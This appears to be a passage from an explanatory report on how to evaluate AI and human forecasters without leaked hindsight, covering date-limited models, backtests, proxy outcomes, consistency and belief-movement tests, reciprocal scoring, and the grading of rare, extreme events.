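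The cleanest way to keep later knowledge out of a model is to train it only on text from before a cutoff date. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, each on web pages collected up to a different year between 2013 and 2024. They also used each year's own documents to build the follow-up training that teaches a model to follow instructions, since modern examples might contain modern facts. Researchers can therefore test the 2013 model on events from 2014 onwards without its training data revealing the outcomes.

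Researchers can use these models to measure how much hindsight improves predictions. Yan and colleagues had them rate 61,290 company headlines as good or bad for the share price. For models trained only on text from before the year in question, a one-standard-deviation rise in the rating predicted a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. The figure was 0.330 for the 2024 model, whose training data included text from after most of the headlines were published.

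These date-limited models are far smaller and less capable than leading models. Each has 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) puts the largest models in such yearly series at 4 billion. Qian and colleagues tested eleven date-limited models on financial facts and found that they scored near chance even for years their training covered. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents its series, which starts in 1999, as a conservative benchmark rather than as strong performers. Even a clean test of a weak model is little evidence of how the agency's adviser would have done. The AI researcher Owain Evans has proposed training a language model on text up to 2019 and asking it to predict things like Covid-19. That test would be far more informative if somebody paid to train a large model.

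### Replaying the news

Two systems from 2026 combine several of these remedies. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) replay settled Polymarket questions against a fixed archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments. The database returns nothing written after the chosen date, so the test doesn't depend on the model avoiding later posts. They tested nine small and medium-sized models, all older than the test period, on 216 questions. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight. The best, Qwen3-32B, improved from 0.234 to 0.179.

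The archive made forecasts worse on entertainment questions, most of which asked whether a certain song would top the charts. The answer is usually no, and models without the archive mostly predicted that. Models with the archive found evidence of excited fans and gave the songs a higher chance.

Hindcast probably overstates the benefit of searching, because its questions were selected using their outcomes. An AI judge kept only markets for which earlier, correctly dated Reddit posts strongly supported the side that eventually won. This tended to remove markets on which Reddit was confidently wrong, where reading it would have hurt forecasts most. The selection also balanced yes and no answers, whereas 83% of the original markets ended in no.

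FutureSim moves forward one day at a time, from 24 December 2025 to 28 March 2026. Each simulated morning, the agent gets that day's news from an archive of 7.36 million articles, learns the outcomes of any resolved questions, and can revise its forecasts. It has no internet access. The 330 questions need short answers, such as the name of Nepal's next prime minister, and the agent must come up with the candidates itself. The best agent, GPT-5.5, ranked the right answer first 25% of the time. Several others scored worse than they would have by making no forecasts.

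To build the question set, Goel and colleagues started with more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles and discarded a lot of material. One rejected question asked which country a regional health body would review alongside the United States in April 2026 over measles elimination status. The official notice naming Mexico came out in January, inside the test period, but a model with web search judged that the answer was already clear in November 2025.

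They also removed questions that models could answer confidently from news up to June 2025, and questions that models still got wrong with the whole web available in April 2026. Both steps are sensible, since the first group was too easy and the second probably contained errors. However, the 25% then depends partly on which questions were removed. It shows that GPT-5.5 was ahead of its rivals, but not how often it would be right about questions an official happened to ask.

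### When a backtest is enough

A backtest is usually good enough to compare two versions of one system. If both use the same language model and the same saved pages, they have about the same access to leaked outcomes, so most of the distortion cancels out. The agency could compare two sets of instructions for its adviser in an afternoon and drop the worse one. In FutureSim, a replay costs about $50 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, plus up to $50 for checking the answers.

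The effect of a leak does not cancel out when one version is better placed to exploit it. A version that reads twice as many pages on the live web will find more of the pages that give the answer away, and will seem to have better judgement. A version built on a newer model may have learned more of the answers in training. If the agency tries many versions, it should also test the winner on questions it has held back.

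Claims about absolute skill, such as "as accurate as a superforecaster" or "right to within five points", need a live test, with forecasts recorded before anybody knows the answers. The Brier scores of top forecasters differ by around 0.01, and one leaked document per question can improve a score by that much. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing a finished system on live prediction markets, with the aim of making a profit.

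Live forecasts from earlier models can also help check a later model's backtests. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's answers to past questions with forecasts that two earlier OpenAI models had made live for ForecastBench. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger on questions that settled just before its December 2025 cutoff than on those that settled just after, which suggests leakage. Using other reference models, they found no significant leak in five more systems, though those tests could easily have missed a leak smaller than about 0.05. An agency that starts logging its adviser's forecasts now can use them to check the next version's backtests in the same way.

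## Signals available before the outcome

Suppose the measles adviser also gives a 70% chance that the country will count fewer than 500 cases in 2036 if the adviser's ten-year campaign goes ahead. Nobody can score that forecast for a decade. A backtest wouldn't help much, because it would need a capable model whose training ended ten years ago.

The agency can still look for warning signs. It can check early results, see whether the adviser's probabilities are consistent with each other, track how they change, and compare them with other people's.

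### Early results

A proxy outcome is an early measurement that stands in for the final one. For the campaign, an obvious proxy is vaccine coverage among kindergarteners in 2027. Drug trials also use proxies, because waiting for deaths or tumours can take years.

In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for relying on a proxy. Once we know the proxy, knowing which treatment a patient received should tell us nothing more about the final outcome. If A is the treatment, S the proxy and Y the final outcome, then

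P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S).

For the campaign, this means two districts with the same coverage must face the same later risk of measles, whether or not the campaign produced that coverage.

A heart-drug trial that reported its first results in the same year shows how badly a plausible proxy can fail. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they or a third drug also save lives. The researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 75% of them, and the researchers randomly assigned only these patients to either that drug or a placebo. Everyone assigned to a drug had therefore already done well on the proxy, suppression of extra beats.

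The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) counted 56 deaths among 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, against 22 among 725 on placebo, and the researchers stopped giving patients either drug. The final count, in Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991), was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Over an average of ten months, 8.3% of patients on the drugs died, against 3.5% on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

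The full report, *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991), could not explain the extra deaths. Perhaps the beats were mainly a sign of a damaged heart, so removing them did little good, while the drugs did harm in some other way. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes both problems in general terms. A treatment can affect the final outcome without acting through the proxy, or an unmeasured factor can influence both the proxy and the outcome.

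The vaccination campaign could run into either problem. It might raise national coverage by reaching families in districts that were already at 93%, while leaving a district at 70% as exposed as before. Past records might also exaggerate the effect of coverage, if districts with good health departments have both higher coverage and faster responses to outbreaks.

Using several proxies at once makes the first problem less likely. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed a way to combine them, called a surrogate index:

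1. Take old records that include both the early measurements and the final outcome.
2. Fit a formula to them that predicts the final outcome from the early measurements S and background facts X. In symbols, this is μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X].
3. Run the new experiment and collect only the early measurements.
4. Use the formula to predict everyone's final outcome, and compare the average for treated and untreated people.

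*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) gives three conditions that must hold for the answer to be right. First, the experiment must assign treatment at random, or as good as at random given X. Second, Prentice's condition must hold, now written A ⊥ Y | S, X, where ⊥ means "is independent of". Third, early results must predict the final outcome in the new experiment just as they did in the old records, which is written G ⊥ Y | S, X, where G is whether a person belongs to the experiment or the old records.

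The method can work well. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from estimates based on 18 months of actual revenue. Using revenue from the first one to six months directly was much less useful, since policies chosen that way did not detectably beat the existing one. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), a study of experiments at Netflix, concludes that the company gains more from running many short tests than it loses by not measuring long-term effects directly.

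These companies run many experiments and can later check the index against what happened. The agency has only one campaign, and no earlier decade of similarly falling vaccine coverage to compare it with. It could still add a few sharper proxies, such as coverage in the worst tenth of districts. If those don't improve in the first two or three years, the 70% forecast is probably too high.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

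The agency can test an adviser's forecasts for consistency on the day the adviser makes them. If the adviser gives a 50% chance of at least 500 cases in 2036 and, when asked separately, a 60% chance of fewer than 500, at least one number must be wrong. Somebody could sell the adviser a bet on each side, for 50 and 60 cents, with each bet paying one dollar if it wins. Exactly one bet would win, so the seller would keep ten cents.

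Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into an automatic test. A language model takes a set of forecast questions and writes logically related ones. The forecaster answers each question separately, and a program calculates how much profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. There are ten checks, including these:

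| Check | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | At least 500 cases, and fewer than 500 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | Fewer than 100 cases, and fewer than 500 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 95% coverage by 2030, and fewer than 500 cases in 2036 |

In the conditional check, an adviser might give a 40% chance of reaching 95% coverage, and an 80% chance of fewer than 500 cases if that happens. The adviser must then give a 32% chance of both happening.

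The profit calculation assumes that prices move against the trader with each bet, so the guaranteed profit is smaller than in the simple example. For answers p and r to a question and its negation, it is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r)).

Answers of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, the level at which a pair fails the test. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they score about 0.057 because the same gap counts for more near 0% and 100%.

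Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight language models from 2024. One of the best reasoning models at the time, o1-mini, failed the negation check on more than half the pairs. Across forecasters, failures on the conditional check correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. Error rates on a general-knowledge exam correlated at only 0.55 and 0.38. The conditional check is promising, though there were few forecasters and better models tend to be better at everything. Failures on the negation check tracked Brier scores much less closely, with correlations of 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other.

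Making a forecaster consistent doesn't make it accurate. When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to remove contradictions, it became more consistent on the checks they had used but did not reliably forecast better. Removing contradictions may gain too little to matter, since most of a forecaster's error comes from what it doesn't know. If its probabilities for an event and the opposite add up to 1 + e, subtracting e/2 from each lowers their combined Brier score by e²/2, whatever happens. For answers of 50% and 60%, that is an improvement of only 0.0025 per question.

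A forecaster can also pass some checks without knowing anything. One that answers 50% to every question passes the negation check, because the two answers add up to 100%. It fails the conditional check, because 50% of 50% is 25% and it would still answer 50%. But a forecaster who was certain that measles would vanish next year could pass all ten checks.

Some consistency checks may be too easy for newer models. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, most models scored very well at giving consistent probabilities for the possible outcomes of one event. That is probably easier than giving consistent answers to related questions asked separately. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that settle in 2028, which researchers can use to compare forecasters now.

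### How a forecast moves

The adviser will revise its long-range forecasts as news arrives. A rational forecaster can't expect to revise a forecast in a particular direction. If the adviser forecasts 50% today and expects to forecast 60% next month, it should already forecast 60%.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derived a test from this. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in a forecast, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. To see why, take a single change from p to p′. Movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

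(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The forecaster expects p′ to equal p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. The test therefore doesn't require knowing the outcome, or even what news the forecaster received.

Suppose the adviser forecasts once a year whether the US will regain measles elimination status by 2036, and says 50%, 70%, 50% and then 70%. Each of the three changes adds 0.2² = 0.04, so the total movement is 0.12. Uncertainty has fallen by only 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21. The forecasts have moved three times as much as that fall would justify, which looks like overreaction to news.

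However, one path like this proves little. The formula gives zero for any change that starts at 50%, so the excess of 0.08 comes entirely from the drop from 70% back to 50%. A perfectly rational forecaster at 70% might have been waiting for news equally likely to move the forecast to 90% or to 50%. A move to 50% would produce this same excess, and a move to 90% would produce an equal shortfall.

For a forecast that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin can rule out a rational forecaster with 95% confidence only when total movement exceeds about 2.07, which would take 52 swings of 20 percentage points. The agency would do better to pool the adviser's revisions on many unrelated questions and test whether the average excess movement is zero. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using this test only when the pooled movement is at least 3.

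Real forecasters often fail the test. Among more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, movement was 20% higher than the fall in uncertainty. For sports prices on the betting exchange Betfair, the two were nearly equal once the researchers removed very rapid changes. So an adviser with some excess movement may still be useful, and the agency could try making the adviser's revisions smaller.

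Language models complicate the test because they can give different answers to the same question even when there is no news. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the test to an AI agent and allows for this variation. Random variation with a standard deviation of σ adds 2σ² to the expected movement at each step. If σ is five percentage points, noise alone would add 0.26 to the expected movement over a year of weekly forecasts, which is more than a rational forecaster would be expected to show in going from 50% to certainty. Averaging several answers each week reduces the noise. But it fully affects a user who gets only one answer, so it is arguably a fault that the test should detect.

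*Martingale Score* (2025) tests whether a model is biased toward its initial forecast when it revises. Over many questions, it checks whether the initial probability predicts the direction of the revision. If high forecasts tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, the model is probably treating new evidence as support for its initial forecast.

Poor forecasting is harder to detect on a single question when the adviser never changes its forecast. If the forecast stays at 60% every year until 2036, its movement and its fall in uncertainty are both zero until the outcome is known.

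### Agreement with other forecasters

When no outcome is available, an organiser can pay forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed recruiting people with strong forecasting records and dividing them into separate teams. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer they come. If all the forecasters expect the others to work hard and forecast well, each one's best guess at the other team's median is their own best guess at the truth.

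When forecasters are rewarded for agreeing with each other, any shared answer can win. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who win a prize if they all give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. All three could say zero without doing any work, and none would gain by changing their answer alone. But they argue that one forecaster whom the others trust to do serious work is enough to change this, if the others also expect serious work to lead everyone to the same answer. Anyone who said zero would then lose the prize.

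Another objection is that a forecaster might ignore an obscure but important article because the other team won't have seen it. But if each of 50 people on that team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The organiser can also keep team membership secret to prevent friends on different teams from agreeing on answers.

In their experiment, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid cases, for later the same month. Participants paid for matching a panel of superforecasters were about as accurate as those paid for matching reality (p = 0.40), and both groups beat people with no incentive to be accurate. On a second measure, which covered whole ranges of possible values, those paid for matching reality did slightly better (p = 0.03). This is decent evidence that the method makes people try.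 But the researchers also paid the superforecasters for matching reality, so the panel had an incentive to be accurate that it wouldn't have on a question about 2036.

A second study removed that link to outcomes. In August 2020, two teams of top forecasters predicted US Covid deaths under 13 different policies. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. The forecasters' median estimate of deaths in 2020 without any new policy was 280,000, but the country reported almost 379,000. The actual figure was within their stated range, and the ranking of policies may still have been good. But nobody could have told from the teams' close agreement that the estimated total was far too low.

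In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the differences were usually small.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that never needs an outcome:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and give their own.
2. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing.
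3. When it closes, the last forecast takes the place of the outcome.
4. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else gets paid for how much they improved on the forecast before theirs.

If the previous forecast was p, the new one is q and the last one is r, the payment is

r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

A forecaster who moves the market from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the last forecast is 80%, and loses 0.17 if it is 40%.

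The flat fee protects against forecasters who lie to sway the next one. A forecaster who believes 49% might say 99%, and the next forecaster, who knows very little, might believe it and also say about 99%. If the market scored the first against the second, the first would earn more by lying, because confident forecasts that agree earn more than uncertain ones. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that forecasters earn the most by being honest if enough other people with independent information forecast between the two. The market should also close at random. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the last trader is extremely powerful and mustn't know in advance that they are last.

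The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, start from the same beliefs and have separate evidence with independent errors. Srinivasan and colleagues reply that ordinary prediction markets need the same independence to guarantee honesty. They add that people who all repeat one number earn nothing, because nobody improves on the previous forecast. That discourages lazy copying but doesn't prevent a mistake that everyone makes sincerely. If all the forecasters rely on the same faulty survey of vaccine coverage, the last forecast will contain the same fault, and the market will pay people for moving towards that forecast.

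AI forecasters make this problem worse. Fifty copies of a language model won't each have an independent chance of finding an obscure article. In work on settling questions, Kota found that even models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes.

There is little evidence on how such markets work in practice. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls them a "bubble without a fundamental value". It describes one market on whether scientific results would replicate, which the organisers settled at its final prices because the replications were taking too long. Its forecasts turned out to be 75% correct, but the traders had thought they were betting on real outcomes, so the result doesn't show what happens when traders know the market will settle at its own prices. Srinivasan and colleagues name real-world tests as the most important next step.

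Tetlock helped design reciprocal scoring. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), which he wrote with two co-authors, presents such measures as a supplement to scores based on real outcomes. That seems the right use for them. The agency could ask the same panel about 2027 and 2036, and give less weight to the panel's 2036 forecasts if its 2027 forecasts prove inaccurate.

### Which signals deserve most weight

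Each of these checks can expose a bad forecast, but none is enough to show that a forecast is good. Early results deserve the most weight because only they bring in new facts. Contradictions come next, since a single clear one proves that some number is wrong. The movement test needs many revisions to show anything. Agreement between teams is the weakest check. If two teams disagree, at least one is wrong, but both may be, and teams that agree may have read the same reports.

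Suppose the adviser takes all its probabilities from one respected epidemic model. It will never contradict itself, it will agree with everyone else who uses that model, and it will have little reason to revise its probabilities in quiet years. If the model wrongly assumes that vaccine refusal has stopped spreading, the coverage figures for 2028 could reveal the mistake years before 2036, but the other three checks probably wouldn't.

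## Rare, extreme and irreversible events

Suppose the agency asks two advisers for the chance of at least 100,000 measles cases next year. One says 1% and the other says 0.1%. If such an epidemic would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $100 million at 1% and $10 million at 0.1%, so the agency has good reason to want to know which adviser is right.

The Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%. If the true probability is 1%, a forecast of 0.1% worsens the expected score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. The penalty is the same if the two numbers are reversed. Detecting a gap of 0.01 between two good forecasters takes hundreds of questions, and this gap is more than a hundred times smaller.

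The log score does better. Measured in nats (natural-log units), a forecast of 0.1% scores on average about 0.014 lower per question than the correct forecast if the truth is 1%, and a forecast of 1% scores about 0.0067 lower if the truth is 0.1%. The gap between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of the odds by which the outcomes favour one over the other, so odds of 20 to 1 for the right figure require a gap of ln 20, or about 3.0. On average, reaching that gap takes roughly 210 independent questions if the truth is 1% and 445 if it is 0.1%, or centuries for the agency at one question a year.

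If one forecast puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%, nearly all the evidence for the higher figure would come from a single epidemic year. A year without an epidemic favours 0.1% by only 1.009 to 1. An epidemic favours 1% by 10 to 1, which outweighs about 250 quiet years. A resolver who records an epidemic by mistake shifts the comparison just as much, so wrong resolutions can easily outweigh the real evidence about small probabilities.

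### What a quiet record shows

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, a 95% upper limit on its probability per trial is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It follows because an event with probability p in each trial has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of never occurring, or about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. For example, 300 trials without the event give an upper limit of about 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without the event, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million.

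A factory can run that many trials, but for nuclear war we have only the historical record. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Treating those 80 or so years as trials gives an upper limit of just under 4% on the annual risk, which is compatible with a true risk of 1% or of 0.01%. Even that limit assumes the years are repeats of one experiment, which they hardly are, because the weapons, governments and alliances have changed so much.

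Some events, such as the collapse of a particular ice sheet, can happen only once. Forecasts of such an event can be graded against at most one positive outcome, and once it occurs, they are no longer useful as warnings.

Forecasts of an event that would kill everyone are even harder to grade. Anyone alive to check will find that the event has never happened, whether the yearly risk was 0.001% or 10%, so the rule of three doesn't apply. Scoring also rewards the wrong forecast, because a forecaster receives a grade only if the event does not happen. If the true chance is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected log score is (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0. A forecaster who reports 0% every year therefore gets a perfect score whenever a grade is given.

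### Grading only the disasters

When disasters leave survivors, people tend to make the opposite mistake and check forecasts only after a disaster has happened. After the 2008 financial crisis, the press celebrated economists who had predicted it. An Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for not warning the public before a 2009 earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

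*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) recounts both cases and shows that scoring forecasts only when a disaster happens rewards whoever always predicts disaster. For a yes-or-no question, the expected Brier penalty is then q(1 − p)², where p is the forecast probability of disaster and q is the true probability. The penalty is lowest at p = 1 whatever the value of q. Scoring only disasters is the extreme case of weighting a score by the outcome.

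The argument also works for quantities. Suppose the agency multiplies the log penalty by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y, and g(y) is the forecaster's honest probability density. A forecaster who reports f expects a penalty of

−∫ w(y) g(y) ln f(y) dy.

Apart from a constant factor, this is the ordinary log penalty for someone whose honest density is w(y)g(y), rescaled to add up to 1, so the best report is that rescaled density. If w is 1 for totals of at least 10,000 cases and 0 otherwise, the forecaster scores best by claiming to be certain that the total will reach 10,000.

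Lerch and colleagues demonstrate this with 10,000 simulated outcomes in which a third of the variation is predictable. One forecaster makes perfect use of the predictable part, and another ignores it. A third, the "extremist", takes the perfect forecast and adds 2.5 standard deviations to it. The table gives their continuous ranked probability scores (CRPS), where lower is better.

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only | All outcomes, weighted towards high thresholds |
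|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Ignores the signal | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores best when forecasts are graded only on the highest outcomes, but only if outcomes are fairly hard to predict. With a strong enough signal, the perfect forecaster scores best even on those outcomes.

This kind of grading makes honest forecasters look bad even when nobody is gaming it. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. If the manager reviews only such days, the demand forecasts will look too low even if they are well calibrated, because the manager has picked days when demand was surprisingly high. Grouping days by forecast instead, as a calibration check does, avoids this problem.

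### A threshold fixed in advance

An agency that cares mostly about extremes can still say so in its scoring rule, provided it fixes the weights beforehand. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

which is the ordinary CRPS with a weight w(z) on each threshold z. Quiet years count as well as bad ones, so honesty remains the best policy.

In a simplified case, the year's total will either stay below 10,000 or pass 20,000, and the chance that it passes 20,000 is 5%. The weight is 1 between those two numbers and 0 elsewhere. For every threshold in that range, an honest adviser gives a 5% chance that the total will exceed it, and an alarmist gives 100%. After a disaster, the honest adviser's penalty is 10,000 × 0.95², or 9,025, and the alarmist's is zero. After a quiet year, the penalties are 25 and 10,000. The honest adviser's average penalty is 475, and the alarmist's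 is 9,500.

Giving extreme events more weight in a score doesn't shorten the wait for enough outcomes to tell forecasts apart. Lerch and colleagues compared a correct forecast with one that gave extremes too much probability. For thresholds far out in the tail, the plain log score picked out the correct forecast more reliably than the weighted scores did. The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains why. If one of two forecasts is right, the most powerful test compares the probabilities they gave to everything that happened, and a score that concentrates on the tail ignores some of that information.

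Ignoring the tail altogether would be a mistake, though. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that more capable language models did better when researchers scored forecasts at one conventional threshold, but worse when researchers scored the same forecasts with a rule that included the upper tail. The more capable models were better at spotting growth and raised the top of their ranges accordingly. That helped when growth continued, but hurt their scores in the more common cases where the outcome stayed near the middle.

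Some scholars want scores that punish underestimates of a catastrophe more than overestimates, because underestimates can do more harm. In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Tetlock and two co-authors advise against this. They would keep the forecasts honest and let policymakers allow for the difference in harm when deciding what to do. They would rather educate officials who ignore any risk below 1% than inflate the forecasts. This seems right, since an agency that knows its forecasters are exaggerating will start discounting their forecasts.

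### Replaying a simulated world

In a simulated world, researchers can repeat the same year as often as they like. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) use this in *ForecastBench-Sim*, a benchmark from the institute that runs ForecastBench. It works like this:

1. Run a simulated world to a chosen moment and save it.
2. Write a report on its current state and history. The forecaster sees nothing else.
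3. Ask for the probability of some later event.
4. Restart the saved world 1,000 times with different random numbers, and count how often the event happens.
5. Score the forecast against that frequency instead of a single outcome.

If the event happens in 10 of the 1,000 replays, its probability is about 1%. The grader can then give a forecaster who said 0.1% the 0.014-nat penalty on that one question, without averaging over hundreds of others.

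The benchmark's questions on rare events come from two games. (A disease model supplies its questions about vaccination campaigns.) Micropolis is an open-source version of SimCity, in which cities grow, decay and suffer disasters such as plane crashes. Lee and colleagues let 15 cities run without a mayor and asked about the next three to ten game years. In FreeCiv, five computer-controlled civilizations trade, fight and build. The researchers gave questions from both games to 24 language models. A tail question here is about an event whose true probability is above zero but no more than 5%.

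| | Micropolis | FreeCiv |
|---|---|---|
| Tail questions | 940 | 300 |
| Average true probability | 1.5% | 2% |
| Average forecast, lowest to highest model | 5% to 30% | 13% to 34% |
| Models that beat a constant 5% | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Models that beat past frequencies from other worlds | 16 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

Every model overestimated rare events on average, some of them enormously. In Micropolis, more capable models overshot by less.

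The comparison with a constant 5% forecast puts the models at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues chose the tail questions by their true probabilities, so the constant forecast relies on the fact that no probability in the set exceeds 5%. The models weren't told this, and the reports they were given left out some of the simulator's information. Even an ideal forecaster reading those reports would probably overestimate somewhat on questions selected this way. Past frequencies are the fairer baseline because they don't use the 5% limit either, and the models' results against them are mixed.

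This kind of selection rewards low probabilities. It doesn't reward overpredicting disaster, because it happens before any outcome is drawn. In FreeCiv, the models that did best on tail questions were mostly those that gave low probabilities to everything. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first of 24 on the tail questions but 22nd on questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%. Gemini 3 Flash ranked first on the mid-range questions and 18th on the tail. An agency that chose its adviser by tail scores alone could end up with one that rates every risk as low.

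The size of the overshoot also depends on how many questions each prompt contains. In a test of eight models on Micropolis, tail forecasts were 15 percentage points too high on average when each prompt held one question, and 7 points too high when it held fifty. GPT-5 Mini answered about a quarter of the single-question prompts with exactly 0.65, a number that appeared in the prompt as a formatting example. Removing those answers narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

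When the models forecast quantities, they often erred in the other direction, setting their upper estimates too low. Lee and colleagues gave 28 models historical US measles records from seasons that began between 1928 and 1962. At 20 weeks ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 82% of the time, compared with at most 25% for a well-calibrated forecast. In FreeCiv, the figure was 56% at the longest horizon. So a model advising on measles might give too high a probability to a named disaster and still put its upper estimate of the case count too low. People do something similar. According to *Improving judgments of existential risk*, they overweight tiny probabilities that a question brings to their attention and otherwise tend to ignore them. Nobody has shown that the cause is the same in language models.

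### How far a game can take us

If an event never occurs in a thousand replays, then by the rule of three, its probability could still be up to 0.3%. Lee and colleagues left 826 questions about such events out of the Micropolis tail set. More replays would lower this limit and take little compute. One ten-year run of a Micropolis city takes about a ninth of a second on one processor core, so the three million runs needed to bound an event's probability at one in a million would take about four days.

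The bigger problem is that skill in a game may not carry over to the real world. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) warn, in an earlier version of *ForecastBench-Sim* that used only FreeCiv, that the game's fixed rules and simple computer opponents may be poor practice for a world of adaptive human adversaries. In the later version, overall model rankings correlate strongly with those of Metaculus' FutureEval (0.90) but much less with those of ForecastBench (0.37). Much of the agreement may only reflect that more capable models do better at most things, since none of the correlations is clearly different from zero after adjusting for general capability.

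A simulator contains only the disasters its designers thought of. A model could learn the exact frequency of plane crashes in Micropolis and still be no better at anticipating a kind of accident that has never happened.

### Precursors, pools and steps

Forecasters can be graded on precursors, the more common events that tend to come before a catastrophe. The agency can't grade a forecast of 100,000 measles cases, but it can ask whether any state will have an outbreak of 500 cases, or whether vaccination coverage in any large city will fall below 85%. *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends choosing indicators that each correlate strongly with the final outcome but only weakly with each other, so that they don't all measure the same thing. It also notes the main difficulty, that forecasting these indicators well helps only if they really are precursors. Nobody can check the correlation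 for a catastrophe that has never happened.

Near misses are the most tempting precursors to use and the hardest to interpret. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty judged it a false alarm. Analysts may disagree about whether this shows that nuclear war was one bad decision away or that the safeguards, including the officer, worked. The agency would face the same argument over an outbreak that stopped at 99 cases. It can grade a forecast of the number of near misses, but it can't estimate the risk of disaster from that number without knowing how often a near miss turns into a disaster.

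Pooling rare events gives a larger sample to test forecasts against. If an adviser correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events, such as dam failures, bank collapses and outbreaks in different countries, about ten should happen, and the total should nearly always fall between 4 and 17. If the true chances were 0.1%, there would usually be no more than three. This is a workable test of whether the adviser's 1% forecasts are right on average, but an adviser who is right about dams and wrong about outbreaks could still pass it. The events must also be mostly independent, and bank collapses may not be, because one financial crisis can cause a hundred of them.

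Chris Adams, a forecaster interviewed for RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, thinks that mid-range forecasts of quantities give more useful insights than yes-or-no questions about rare events. The agency can learn something about how measles outbreaks spread from every year's case count, whereas the answer to whether there were at least 100,000 cases is almost always no. It would still have to extrapolate from ordinary years to an extreme one, and measles may spread differently once hospitals fill up or parents panic.

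Splitting a catastrophe into steps is another way to avoid tiny numbers. An event with a 0.1% chance might require three things in a row, each with a 10% chance once the one before has happened. People find 10% easier to think about than 0.1%, and telling 10% from 20% at odds of 20 to 1 takes only 70 or 80 questions. However, only one attempt in a hundred reaches the last step, so the agency will mostly be grading forecasts of the first. Errors also multiply, so a forecaster who doubles each of the three probabilities overstates the risk by a factor of eight. A tree of such steps can also leave out a route to disaster, or list so many routes that the total grows too large, because people often give separately named possibilities more probability in total than they give the whole.

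Splitting works best when researchers can rerun every step, which they can do with a language model but not with a war. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses splitting to estimate the chance that a language model will produce a particular harmful output. That chance may be as low as one in a billion, which still matters for a system that writes billions of replies. The method breaks it into a chain of larger conditional probabilities, and researchers can run the model as often as they need at each step. Nine steps of 10% each, for example, multiply to one in a billion.

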